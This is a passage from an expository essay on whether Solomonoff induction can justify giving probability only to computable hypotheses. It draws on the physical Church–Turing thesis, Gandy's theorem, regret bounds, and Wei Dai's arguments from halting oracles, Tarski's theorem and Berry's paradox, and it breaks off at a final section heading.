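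Deutsch compares probabilities, so random outcomes do not conflict with his principle. Classical physics does conflict with it, for the same reason that it conflicts with Piccinini's version of the bold thesis. Deutsch therefore replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, and argued that, as far as anyone knows about the interactions in nature, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. On whole numbers, his machine still computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can calculate its behavior, though very slowly, by multiplying matrices.

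Deutsch regards the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He finds no *a priori* reason why physical laws should stay within the limits of algorithms, but he holds that the principle underlies the original Church–Turing thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* attributes this last claim to a confusion about the notion of computation. If that criticism is right, the success of the original thesis doesn't support the principle.

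Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, went further towards an explanation. He expected that universal computers could simulate any physical system, and gave conditions under which they could: information has a finite density, and it travels at a finite rate in a space with finitely many dimensions. A box of a given size then has only finitely many possible states, and over a short time only its nearby surroundings can affect it. The conditions also seem to supply the missing reason why a speed is never incomputable, since the digits of an arbitrary real number contain infinite information. But Wolfram stated the conditions in one sentence and did not prove that they are enough.

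### Gandy's theorem

Gandy had already proved a theorem of this kind in 1980, for discrete and deterministic mechanical devices. According to *Practical intractability* (2012), he also showed that if one significantly weakens his restrictions, in almost any way, every function on the whole numbers becomes calculable. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate the theorem as one about space and time. They have five premises:

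- The laws are the same everywhere.
- The laws are the same at all times.
- A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
- There is a fixed time T such that the state of a region after T depends only on what was within distance 1 of it before.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a resting state, and it is still true at every later time that only a finite region is not at rest.

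We can prove that such a world is computable by dividing space into cubes with sides of length 1, each with the same finite number n of possible states. The state of a cube after time T depends only on its own earlier state and those of the 26 cubes that touch it. The law of nature is therefore a table with n^27 rows, one for each combination of states (134,217,728 rows if n is 2). The table is finite, so some program contains it. Since only finitely many cubes are ever out of the resting state, the program can also store the exact state of the whole world. It looks up the new state of each cube and repeats this for as many steps as required.

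Arrighi and Dowek show that the theorem fails if any premise is missing. If the laws may differ from place to place, cube number j could reverse a bit stored in it exactly when program j halts. Storing a 0 in cube j and reading it a moment later would then show whether program j halts. If a cube may have infinitely many states, a single cube could hold any whole number and apply an incomputable function to it in one step. If influences may travel at any speed, a row of j marked cubes could reverse the bit at its end exactly when program j halts.

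The cubes with different laws satisfy all of Wolfram's conditions, so those conditions are not enough without the uniformity of nature. Uniformity is easy to accept, but the premise about the resting state is more questionable. Arrighi and Dowek describe it as just a way of stating that the initial state is computable. The theorem therefore shows that laws of this kind never turn a computable state into an incomputable one, but not that the world started in a computable state.

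### The quantum version

In quantum theory, the premise of finitely many states is false even for the simplest system. The state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, consists of two complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1, and there are infinitely many such pairs. The theory's general postulates do not guarantee computability either. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that they permit an evolution that takes a number j and a bit, and reverses the bit exactly when program j halts. This evolution meets the postulates' requirement of being unitary, which means roughly that it is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1.

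Arrighi and Dowek therefore replace the premise about states with the premise that any measurement on a finite region has only finitely many possible outcomes. They also require the evolution to be unitary. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner, which shows that a unitary evolution that limits the speed of influences breaks up into operations that each act on a small group of neighbouring cells. When the laws are the same everywhere, these operations are all copies of the same few. Each is a finite matrix, and these matrices take the place of Gandy's table.

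But a matrix contains numbers, and one of them could be incomputable. Repeated measurements would then give an experimenter better and better estimates of it, which no program could match. Arrighi and Dowek exclude this possibility by assumption, allowing only numbers built from fractions and a limited stock of algebraic numbers, such as √2. They note that other choices would work as long as every number is computable. The quantum theorem therefore assumes that the constants of nature are computable, so it can't be used to support that claim or to answer the worry that the learner leaves out incomputable constants.

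Arrighi and Dowek also have doubts about the density premise. Even a single particle on a line has an infinite-dimensional state space, and dividing space into cells may conflict with the principle that no direction in space is special. In their theorem, time advances in steps of T, whereas it is continuous in the equations of quantum theory.

### Proposals that the universe is a computation

A few authors have claimed that the universe is itself a computation, not merely something a computer could simulate. The first was the engineer Konrad Zuse. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, by Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, credits him with building the first working program-controlled general-purpose digital computer, in Berlin in 1941. In the 1960s he suggested that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by one fixed rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a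 computer scientist, observed in 1997 that a very short program can run all possible programs in turn, and so would generate every computable universe, including ours if it is computable. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that the universe is a mathematical structure, and has proposed that its relations are all computable.

If any of these proposals is true, Solomonoff's class of hypotheses is the right one. But they provide little independent evidence for it. Zuse's grid is a conjecture about physics at scales nobody has observed. Schmidhuber's program generates our universe only if our universe is computable, and Tegmark adds computability as a separate hypothesis.

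Szudzik states a more cautious "computable universe hypothesis", that for every way of measuring something, a program can list exactly the results that occur. The hypothesis is only about measurements and leaves open what the world is made of. Szudzik also leaves open whether the incomputability of the wave equation could ever show up in measurements. The hypothesis constrains which results occur but not how often. The possible results of tossing a coin are heads and tails even if the probability of heads is Chaitin's constant. Szudzik's hypothesis could therefore hold in a world whose probabilities lie outside the learner's class.

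### How an incomputable model can describe a computable system

A model is faithful if it allows every measurement result that actually occurs. Szudzik also proves that his hypothesis is true exactly when every faithful model has a computable counterpart that is also faithful, covers the same measurements and rules out at least as much. If the hypothesis is true, a physicist could replace any faithful but incomputable model with a computable one without losing any restriction on what instruments may show.

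Sound shows how this might work. Sound in air obeys the wave equation to a very good approximation, but air consists of molecules, and its pressure is an average over many of them. If the starting wave whose ripples encode the halting problem is measured in metres, its k-th ripple repeats every 2π/2^k metres, so the peaks of the thirtieth ripple are about 6 billionths of a metre apart. Neighbouring air molecules are about 3 billionths of a metre apart on average, so at this scale there is no smooth pressure for the equation to describe. If the wave stops at the thirtieth ripple, its height at the centre at time 1 is a sum of thirty fractions, which a program can add up. The height is incomputable only if the ripples continue for ever.

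On this view, the continuum is a convenience that physicists use because nobody could keep track of the 10^25 molecules in a cubic metre of air, and a smooth function is accurate at the scales they care about. Wolfram describes cellular automata as discrete approximations to differential equations, but if matter is fundamentally discrete, the differential equation is the approximation. Wolfram similarly connects undecidable questions with idealised limits of infinite time, volume or numerical precision.

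However, the theory of the molecules also uses real numbers, for their positions or quantum states, so replacing the air with molecules moves the question to another continuous theory. That theory may still be computable, and Baez's theorem on the evolution of electrically charged particles gives some reason to think so. But its computability would depend on its own details and would not follow from the fact that fluids are idealisations.

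One can also accept the continuum but deny that the problematic starting states ever occur. Copeland and Shagrir report two arguments of this kind by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky. He thought that such a complex starting wave could not be expected to arise naturally, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal places anyway. Computable and incomputable values look the same at a few decimal places, so the second argument provides no evidence that the true value is computable. The first is more convincing, but it changes the claim being defended, because computability then depends on the states that happen to occur as well as on the laws. Pitowsky himself concluded that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability. Copeland and Shagrir add that the starting wave could still occur in another physically possible world governed by the wave equation.

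### Whether physical quantities have infinitely many digits

The physicist Nicolas Gisin holds that a finite volume of space can contain only a finite amount of information. A typical real number contains an infinite amount, because it has infinitely many digits with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Gisin concludes that the position of a particle in a box is not a real number with all its digits already in place. If he is right, incomputable starting positions are artefacts of the mathematics, and the same reasoning would apply to the starting wave with its infinitely many ripples.

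*The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) makes a related argument. In Newton's physics, a distance can encode an infinite amount of information. Quantum theory also allows this, either through a state space with infinitely many dimensions or through the digits of the numbers that specify a state. A consistent principle of finite information density has to forbid both, so physicists would have to work out which numbers quantum theory may use.

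Present theories do not meet this demand, since both Newtonian and quantum mechanics use the continuum. Their success is some evidence for the continuum, though perhaps weak evidence, because a sufficiently fine grid would have predicted the same measurements. The usual evidence for a limit on information comes from black holes, where Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of a given size and energy has a maximum entropy. But entropy measures how many states an observer could tell apart, and specifying a state exactly can take more information than an observer could extract. A single measurement of a qubit yields at most one bit, for example, but the qubit's state is described by numbers with infinitely many digits.

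Gisin's position would not straightforwardly justify Solomonoff's restriction either. He infers that classical physics is indeterministic, because if the digits that a chaotic system reveals do not exist at the start, they must arise by chance. The learner could handle fair chances, but a finite amount of information in a box does not guarantee that the chances are fair, or even computable.

### From the thesis to the prior

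People who use Solomonoff's prior often justify it informally by assuming that the world is computable, meaning that some finite procedure would correctly predict what you will observe next. Any universal machine can carry out that procedure, given the right program. Nobody knows which program that is, so they give every finite program a positive probability, which ensures that the data will never rule out the right one. Shorter programs must also, in the long run, receive more weight than longer ones. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so every program beyond some length must fall below that figure, and the same holds for any other positive threshold.

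This argument is sound given its starting assumption, but that assumption is the physical Church–Turing thesis applied to the observer's data, and nothing else in the argument supports it. There is also a tension between giving every program some probability, on the principle that one shouldn't rule out hypotheses without a reason, and starting with an assumption that rules out every hypothesis that has no program.

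Copeland and Shagrir observe that, by and large, known physical laws lead to computable functions, with the wave equation as the well-known exception. Gandy's theorem explains why a finite and uniform world would be computable. Together these could justify high confidence in the thesis that physical law is computable. But a prior that covers only computable hypotheses gives the thesis a probability of exactly one, which evidence from physics cannot justify. Deutsch, who made the thesis a principle of physics, treats it as something a better theory could overturn.

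The difference between near-certainty and certainty matters because a learner that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never raise that probability, whatever the data. Suppose a physicist is 99 per cent confident that the source of some data is computable and gives the remaining 1 per cent to one particular incomputable hypothesis. If the data are a thousand times more probable under that hypothesis than under the computable ones taken together, its probability rises to about 91 per cent.

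A prior meant for any learning problem should represent a learner's state before it has any evidence, but the case for a computable universe consists largely of evidence, such as the uniformity of nature and the success of particular theories. A physicist today may reasonably build this knowledge into a prior for new experiments. That prior would reflect what physicists currently believe about our universe, and its restriction to computable hypotheses would be only as secure as those beliefs.

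## The view that the learner's own limits justify computable hypotheses

Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked in a comment on Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". The joke suggests a defence of Solomonoff's restriction that requires no thesis about physics. Whatever nature does, people can predict it only by methods they can carry out, and by the original Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry out any method that has fixed rules.

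On this view, each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a method for predicting readings, not a description of how the universe might be. The restriction to computable hypotheses excludes only methods that nobody could follow. An incomputable universe is no problem for this view, provided that the mixture still predicts about as well as any computable method.

### A bound for every sequence

Every measure yields a predictor, and vice versa. We get the measure of a string by multiplying the probabilities the predictor gives to its successive bits. A computable predictor therefore corresponds to a computable measure μ_i, which has positive weight w(i) in the mixture ξ.

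The mixture's prediction for the next bit is an average of its members' predictions. After each bit, the learner multiplies each member's share in the average by the probability that member gave the bit, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but it makes sense even if no member describes the true source of the data, because the shares can simply measure how well each member has predicted so far.

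To score a predictor, we charge it −log p whenever it gave probability p to the bit that then occurred, with logarithms to base 2. This log loss is 0 bits for a certain and correct prediction, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1024. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the string, the losses add up to −log μ_i(x) for the member and −log ξ(x) for the mixture. The mixture's regret, which is its extra loss compared with the member, is therefore

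log [μ_i(x) / ξ(x)].

By dominance, ξ(x) is at least w(i) μ_i(x), so the ratio is at most 1/w(i). Hence, for every string x,

regret ≤ −log w(i).

The proof does not depend on where x came from, so a malicious opponent could have chosen it or an incomputable process could have produced it. Against a predictor with prior weight 2^-100, the mixture loses at most 100 extra bits, however long the sequence continues. It could lose all 100 on ten readings, by giving each a probability of 1/1024 when the other predictor gave it probability 1. A loss of 100 bits is negligible over a trillion readings but large over a thousand, since assigning probability 1/2 to every reading would lose only a thousand bits in total.

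### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes between the reliability and the optimality of a universal predictor. It is reliable for a class of sources if its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from one of them. It is optimal for a class of predictors if its regret against each of them stays bounded on all data. The mixture of all computable measures is both, but reliability helps only if the true source is computable. If the data come from a coin whose bias is Chaitin's constant, no measure in the mixture is the true one, so the convergence theorem does not apply, but the regret bound still does.

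No forecaster can be reliable in every possible world. Calibration is a modest test of reliability. It requires, for instance, that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast chance of rain was 30 per cent. Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens his result by showing that failure is typical from a topological point of view.

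Sterkenburg compares the retreat from reliability to optimality with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work but thought one could show that it works if any method does. Reichenbach's method was the straight rule, which uses the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If a long-run frequency exists, the straight rule's estimates converge to it. A standard objection is that many other rules also converge to it, including ones that give absurd estimates for the first million observations.

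The regret bound improves on Reichenbach's argument because it limits the extra loss at every finite stage, not only in the limit, and covers any pattern that a computable method can exploit. On the sequence 010101..., the straight rule keeps estimating the chance of a 1 at about one half, although a trivial program predicts every bit. The mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most a fixed number of bits. This guarantee holds even though the mixture is incomputable and so is not a method anyone could follow.

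But the guarantee is a comparison. In a world where every computable method predicts badly, the mixture may predict badly too.

### An object that emits the digits of Chaitin's constant

Suppose astronomers find an object that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, one per second. The digits have a short exact description, but no program can generate them. A learner restricted to computable hypotheses seems bound to miss something.

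No computable alternative predicts the digits either. A computable predictor can be used to decompress data. If it gives a string the probability 2^-m, about m bits are enough to reproduce the string. A predictor that gave the first n digits a probability far above 2^-n would therefore allow a program much shorter than n bits to print them, and no such program exists. So every computable predictor has a log loss of at least n bits on the first n digits, minus a constant that depends on the predictor. Assigning probability 1/2 to each digit gives a loss of exactly n bits, and the mixture's loss is at most a constant more than that.

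A rival could have the first 1,000 digits written into its program. It would gain 1,000 bits over the coin, but its program would be about 1,000 bits longer, and it would gain nothing more after the thousandth digit. An astronomer does no better by correctly guessing what the object is. She can work out the first few digits by settling which very short programs halt, and check that they match. This confirms her guess but does not give her the next digit.

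Now suppose that there are two such objects, and that the second repeats each digit just after the first emits it. The bound implies that the learner will not treat every match as a coincidence, even though it has no hypothesis that explains where the digits come from. A very simple program treats the first digit of each pair as a coin toss and copies it for the second. Over 10,000 pairs this program loses 10,000 bits, whereas a learner that treated every digit as a coin toss would lose 20,000. If the program has weight 2^-100, the mixture loses at most 10,100 bits. The bound limits only the total loss, so it does not by itself determine how the loss divides between the two objects.

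The copier does not use what the digits mean, but another program could. Suppose the second object instead reports, after each digit, whether the next program on a list ordered by length ever halts. After n digits, a predictor can run all programs side by side, adding up 2^-length for those that halt, until the total reaches the number the digits form. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never halt. The predictor then loses one bit on each digit and nothing on the reports, and the mixture's total loss stays within a constant of the predictor's.

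If the digits were false and formed too large a number, the total would never reach that number and the predictor would wait forever, so the predictor does not define a computable measure. Solomonoff's best-known prior still includes it, because that prior allows programs that may stop producing output, and the regret bound also holds for semimeasures.

It is much less clear that the digits would help anyone predict ordinary events. Everything an instrument records happens within a finite time, and the idealised learner has unlimited time to compute. It can find out whether a program halts within a trillion steps by running it. If mathematicians are computable, it could also forecast which theorems they will prove next year by simulating them. The digits would save a real astronomer a great deal of calculation, but they would help the idealised learner mainly when something else in the data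 is incomputable too.

### Rivals with infinite programs

The simple bound is not useful for a rival whose program is infinitely long, because such a rival has no weight of its own in the mixture. Some of these rivals are incomputable, such as one whose program contains all the digits of Chaitin's constant. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a bound that covers rivals with infinitely long programs.

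In their set-up, the learner has background information q that its programs can read, such as a snapshot of its computer's files and the World Wide Web. Let M^q(x) be the probability that a universal machine with access to q produces output beginning with x when its program is generated by coin tosses. If q is blank, M^q is Solomonoff's prior. The rival has an infinite program p, and μ_p(x) is the probability that p, supplied with random bits, produces output beginning with x.

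The bound depends on how much the rival's program reveals about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues define this quantity, the algorithmic mutual information between p and x given q, as

MI^q(p : x) = log [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

where M^(p,q) is the same predictor with access to p as well as q. It is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on x would fall if it could also read its rival's program. Their theorem is that, for all p, q and x, the learner's regret against the rival is at most

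MI^q(p : x) + c,

where the constant c depends only on the universal machine.

A universal predictor with access to p can run p, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). Also giving it q lowers this probability by at most another fixed factor, because it can ignore q. Therefore μ_p(x)/M^q(x) is at most a constant times M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x), and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

The learner's regret against the rival with Chaitin's constant written into it depends on the data. If the data are the constant's first n digits, the rival predicts them all and its program holds about n bits of information about them, so the theorem allows a regret of about n bits. If the rival is instead a short piece of code followed by an infinite string of random bits unrelated to the data, its program is just as incompressible but holds little information about the data, so the learner's regret is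 small. The regret therefore depends on how much information the program holds about the data, not on the program's length.

Ebtekar and colleagues then ask where a designer could get a program with a lot of relevant information. Suppose she writes r bits of new code that generates p from q and random bits. They prove that the expected information in p about any given x is at most r bits plus a constant. Their inequality also implies that the probability of exceeding that limit by k bits is at most 2^-k. A designer could get lucky, but she has no method for producing a program that holds much more information about unseen data than she put into it.

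Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic rival can do much better than the learner by assuming the physical Church–Turing thesis for the rival's designer, so that her work is an algorithm running on the information available to her. This brings back part of the assumption that the argument was meant to avoid. In a world with a digit-emitting object, a designer could record a thousand digits and write them into her program. The learner could keep up if its background information included the same recording. The regret theorem holds in any world, but the claim that nobody could build a much better predictor requires that the learner also have access to anything incomputable that influences the designer.

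Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a counterpart about reliability. If a computable measure generates the data, the learner's expected regret against every rival, computable or not, is at most the complexity of that measure given q, plus a constant. They consider this the weaker justification because the world's complexity is not guaranteed to be low, whereas people can know something about the methods available to them.

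### What a bounded total permits

Bounded regret limits how much one predictor's total loss can exceed another's, but even predictors with equal total losses need not converge to the same predictions. Suppose one predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1 − 1/t at each step t from the second onwards. Another gives it a probability of one half at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a probability of 1 at all other steps. After 2^k steps, each has a total loss of exactly k bits. Their predictions never converge, because the second predictor keeps returning to one half while the first predictor's probabilities approach 1.

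The mixture of all computable predictors avoids this failure. If a computable predictor eventually gives every correct bit a probability above one half, some program prints the whole sequence. That program has a weight in the mixture and incurs no loss. The mixture's total loss is therefore finite, so its probabilities for the correct bits must converge to 1.

When the best predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, bounded regret does not guarantee that two predictors converge. Different universal machines give different versions of Solomonoff's predictor, and each version has bounded regret against every other. Yet Sterkenburg reports that for any two versions there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge. Such sequences have probability zero if the data come from a computable measure, but there is no such guarantee in an incomputable world, which is the case the defence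 was designed for. Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion on the same outcomes must eventually agree, so bounded regret is weaker than calibration in his sense. Its advantage is that the mixture can achieve it on every sequence.

The result also depends on scoring predictions by log loss. Suppose the learner instead has to name the next bit, and we count its mistakes. An opponent who knows the learner's probabilities can always choose the bit the learner considers less likely, making it wrong every time. A program that always names 0 and one that always names 1 together make n mistakes in n rounds, so one of them is right at least half the time. The learner falls further behind the better of the two as n grows, although both programs are very simple.

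Under log loss, the same opponent does little damage. The learner loses at least one bit per round, but its total loss can exceed a fair coin's by only a constant. Its probabilities must therefore approach one half, and the margin by which it is wrong each round shrinks toward zero. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it requires the learner's own incomputable probabilities. Still, many real decisions are more like naming a bit than stating a probability, and the argument from optimality is incomplete for those.

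### Whether people reason computably

Many forecasters rely on judgement that they could not write down as rules, so the original Church–Turing thesis does not show that their forecasts are computable.

A person makes only finitely many forecasts in her life, so some program reproduces them all. But the bound is useful only if such a program is much shorter than the list of her forecasts. If she makes 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts, a program that merely stores 10,000 arbitrary answers is about 10,000 bits long and has a weight of about 2^-10,000, so the mixture may lose about 10,000 bits more than she does. Assigning probability 1/2 to each answer would guarantee as much.

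A better reply treats her as part of the environment. If she announces each forecast before the outcome and the learner's readings include her announcements, a short program can adopt them as its own predictions. The mixture then has bounded regret against this program, whether or not her brain is computable. As with the two objects, the bound applies to the total loss on announcements and outcomes together. If she keeps her forecasts to herself, the learner cannot copy them.

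If physics is computable, human reasoning probably is too. But brains are physical, so someone who offers this defence because physics may not be computable cannot assume that human reasoning is. The defence is safest when it claims only that the mixture competes with every method people could write down as rules, rather than with every person.

### Predictors and descriptions of the world

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes the opposite reading and assumes that our world is computed by a program picked uniformly at random and run on a universal machine. Each hypothesis is then a possible universe, perhaps a probabilistic one, and its weight is the prior probability that we live in it. The formulas are the same on both readings, but if the world is incomputable, every hypothesis is false on this second reading, while on the first each is still a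 method that works well or badly.

Ebtekar and colleagues give another reason to treat the hypotheses as predictors. When many distributions are plausible, it is unclear which one counts as the source of the data. It could be an average of them all, the one that fits best, or the one that gave the actual sequence a probability of 1. Their regret theorem avoids the question because its only probabilities are predictions.

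An instrumentalist wants only correct predictions from a theory. A realist also wants it to describe what exists, and a program that outputs probabilities does not obviously do this. For example, the same program for multiplying two numbers can calculate force from mass and acceleration or electrical power from current and voltage, and nothing in its instructions determines which. Physicists supply the meaning when they explain what the symbols stand for.

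The many-worlds and pilot-wave versions of quantum mechanics give the same probabilities for all ordinary measurements but describe very different worlds, one with countless branches and the other with particles that always have definite positions. If two programs always give the same probabilities, new data never change their relative weights, so any preference the learner has between them comes from the prior.

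The digit-emitting object makes the realist's complaint more pressing. The object emits the digits of Chaitin's constant, and no computable hypothesis can express this by generating them. The learner will instead come to rely on programs that treat the digits as tosses of a fair coin. These programs predict the object as well as any computable method can, but they describe it falsely.

The true description can also have some predictive value. An astronomer who believes it, and then finds a second object of the same kind, can expect the two to agree from the first digit. The learner may incur up to 100 bits of extra loss before it predicts as well as the copier. An instrumentalist can accept that as a fixed loss incurred in learning. A realist will reply that the astronomer understood something about the object that the learner never will, however well it predicts. The regret bound doesn't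 answer this objection, and anyone who relies on it to defend Solomonoff's restriction has to stop treating the learner's weights as probabilities about what the world is like.

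## The view that incomputable worlds deserve some probability

The hypothesis that a device answers every halting question correctly is short and easy to understand, but a learner restricted to computable measures can never come to believe it. Wei Dai (2005) illustrates this with a story in *is induction unformalizable?*. Aliens offer to sell black boxes that they claim can tell whether any program halts. They provide a sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. The artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud reasons with Solomonoff's prior, so it gives the claim zero probability, attributes the sample's record to chance and forbids the sale. Dai objects that people would be open to the claim if the evidence were strong enough, so Solomonoff's prior fails to capture what we ordinarily mean by induction.

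Let the readings be the box's answers for programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The claim then allows only one infinite sequence, whose j-th bit is 1 exactly when program j halts. Suppose a computable measure gave this sequence a positive probability. After enough correct answers, the sequence would hold more than half of the remaining probability, so from then on the correct answer would always be the more probable one. A program that stored the early answers could then compute all the others from the measure. No program can do this, so every computable measure gives the sequence probability zero, and so does any mixture of them.

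The learner would still predict the box well, because a count of the programs that halt is enough to recover the answers. The count for the first million answers fits into twenty bits, so the learner's total loss on them is at most twenty bits plus the length of a short program that computes the answers from the count. The learner would usually assign a high probability to the next correct answer, but it would also assign probability one to the box eventually making a mistake.

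*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists an older puzzle of the same kind, the zero prior problem. Someone draws balls from an infinite urn, starting with a uniform prior over the fraction that are black. After n black balls in a row, the probability that the next is black is (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1. But "all the balls are black" requires a fraction of exactly 1, which has prior probability zero, so its probability stays zero after any number of draws. A statistician can fix this by giving the fraction 1 a positive prior probability. We could do the same for the box by adding one incomputable measure to the mixture, since dominance holds for any countable class.

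An incomputable process can still be usefully studied. Solomonoff's predictor is itself incomputable, but mathematicians prove theorems about it and programmers approximate it. This weakens some people's argument that we can give incomputable worlds zero probability because nobody could predict them anyway. A more moderate position is to use Solomonoff's prior for the share of one's confidence that goes to computable worlds and admit that no comparable method exists for the rest. This avoids unjustified certainty, but the remaining share can gain or lose probability only if it contains definite hypotheses that assign probabilities to readings. Dai's two main arguments concern what happens when someone tries to supply all of these hypotheses.

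### The argument from Tarski's theorem

An obvious plan is to state hypotheses in a richer language than a programming language. Dai had earlier proposed a prior based on set theory, a formal language that can express nearly all of mathematics. Every description of an object adds to its weight, and shorter descriptions add more. The halting sequence has a short description in set theory, so the alien box would get a positive probability. But Dai noticed that this prior gives zero probability to another device that decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true. He generalises the point in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, using a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski.

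The theorem is easiest to follow for arithmetic, the language of statements about whole numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". We can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number. A hypothetical device shows 1 for the code of each true sentence and 0 for the code of each false one. To describe its output within arithmetic, we would need a formula True(n) that holds exactly when n is the code of a true sentence. If arithmetic had such a formula, a standard construction would produce a sentence S, with code s, that is equivalent to "True(s) does not hold". If S is true, True(s) does not hold, so S is not true. If S is false, True(s) holds, so S is true. Both cases are contradictory, so arithmetic has no such formula.

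A prior over arithmetical descriptions therefore cannot include the hypothesis that the device is always right. Set theory can define truth in arithmetic, but Tarski's proof applies to set theory too. Whatever logic we choose for stating hypotheses, we cannot use it to describe a device that decides truth in that logic. Dai thinks we would still give a small positive probability to an alien's claim to own such a device.

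A commenter on Dai's post replies that the device is inconceivable and so deserves probability zero. If it could answer every question about the universe, someone could ask whether it will answer "no" to that very question, and neither answer would be correct. Dai responds that his device judges only the sentences of a fixed logic, which are not about the device. He is right about arithmetic, because the sequence of correct answers exists, and a world in which something displays it is no more contradictory than a world with a halting oracle. The commenter's objection is stronger for set theory, where a sentence may be true in one universe of sets and false in a larger one, so it is unclear which universe the device is supposed to be right about. The commenters did not settle this.

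Another objection is that no method of induction could meet Dai's demand, which is to give a non-zero probability to a truth-deciding device for any formal language. Once the range of languages is specified, truth in all of them taken together cannot be defined in any one of them. Dai agrees that the problem affects more than Solomonoff's prior. His argument is therefore a reason not to treat a zero in any prior as proof that something is impossible. It gives no reason to prefer a rival prior, since each rival also gives probability zero to some such device.

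### The argument from Berry's paradox

In Berry's paradox, a phrase such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than a hundred words" appears to define that number in far fewer than a hundred words. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, uses the paradox in an argument about priors.

For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, only finitely many numbers can have a probability above a given threshold, so there is a first number x whose probability is below it. Dai sets the threshold at 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. "The first number to which P gives less than 1/3^^^3" is a short description of x. According to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more probability, something with so short a description should get far more than 1/3^^^3, but P gives it less.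 Since P could be any distribution, Dai concludes that every formal prior fails in this way, not only Solomonoff's.

The argument applies to any prior P that has a definition, even though a full description of x has to include that definition, which may be long. If the definition takes d bits, the description of x takes only slightly more, and a few extra symbols in the threshold can make P(x) as far below 2^-d as we like.

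Other commenters reply that a description raises an object's probability under Solomonoff's prior only if a program can produce the object from it. If P is Solomonoff's prior, no program can use the phrase to find x, because that prior is incomputable. Dai accepts this, but asks how anyone can be sure that no incomputable physical process could find x and present it to us.

With Dai's threshold, nobody could present x, because it would have too many bits to fit into the observable universe. This follows from Solomonoff's prior giving every string of n bits a probability of very roughly 2^-n or more. With a threshold of 2^-1,000, x would have about a thousand bits, and aliens could write it on a sheet of paper. Solomonoff's learner would then lose about a thousand bits on reading it, but every computable predictor with a short program would lose nearly as much, since no short program prints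 x. Only someone who already had an incomputable way of finding x would do much better.

Abram Demski, who also took part in the 2009 discussion, asked whether the paradox depends on assuming that short descriptions make things probable. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. For each n, let x_n be the first number to which P gives a probability of less than 1/3^^^n. Dai defines a second distribution P' that gives x_n a probability of at least 1/3^n and divides the rest in proportion to P. Since 3^^^2 is about 7.6 trillion, P gives x_2 less than one part in 7.6 trillion, while P' gives it at least 1/9, more than 800 billion times as much. This ratio grows without limit with n, so P does not dominate P', even though P' is only slightly harder to define than P.

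This version is a proof, whereas the first relied on an intuition about simplicity. It rules out a definable prior that dominates everything that can be defined using it. This is consistent with the claims made for the mixture of all computable measures, because if P is that mixture, P' is incomputable. In 2005 Dai had left open whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether nobody has yet found the right formalism, or whether our intuitions are wrong.

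### Whether the missing hypotheses affect decisions

The learner could make good use of the alien box without a hypothesis that describes it. One commenter points out that the learner would find a simple rule, that if the box says a program never halts, nobody who runs the program will see it stop. The learner can follow this rule using only the box's answers, which are among its readings. In the 2009 discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, replied more generally that Solomonoff's mixture predicts about as well as any computable way of reasoning, including reasoning about incomputable physics. Dai agreed that a computable human could not win a prediction game against the mixture, but argued that a human could still make better decisions.

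His example is a sequence of ones interrupted by occasional zeros, where the gaps between zeros grow faster than any computable function. In each round a player can either take a guaranteed payoff of 2^-100 or bet that the next bit is 0, which pays 1 if correct. Someone who knows how the sequence is built will take the guaranteed payoff in all but the first few rounds, because zeros are too rare. Solomonoff's learner bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 2^-100. It keeps doing so at positions with a short description, such as twice as far into the sequence as the last zero. After the early rounds, it makes infinitely many of these bets and loses them all, so its total shortfall grows without limit.

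The example is valid, but each failed bet loses only 2^-100, and Dai anticipates the objection that such bets soon become extremely rare. He suggests a variant with shorter gaps, but its zeros also occur at incomputable places, so somebody or something has to supply them. Neither game gives much reason to expect that a learner restricted to computable hypotheses would make noticeably worse decisions in a world like ours.

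### Worlds that contain the learner

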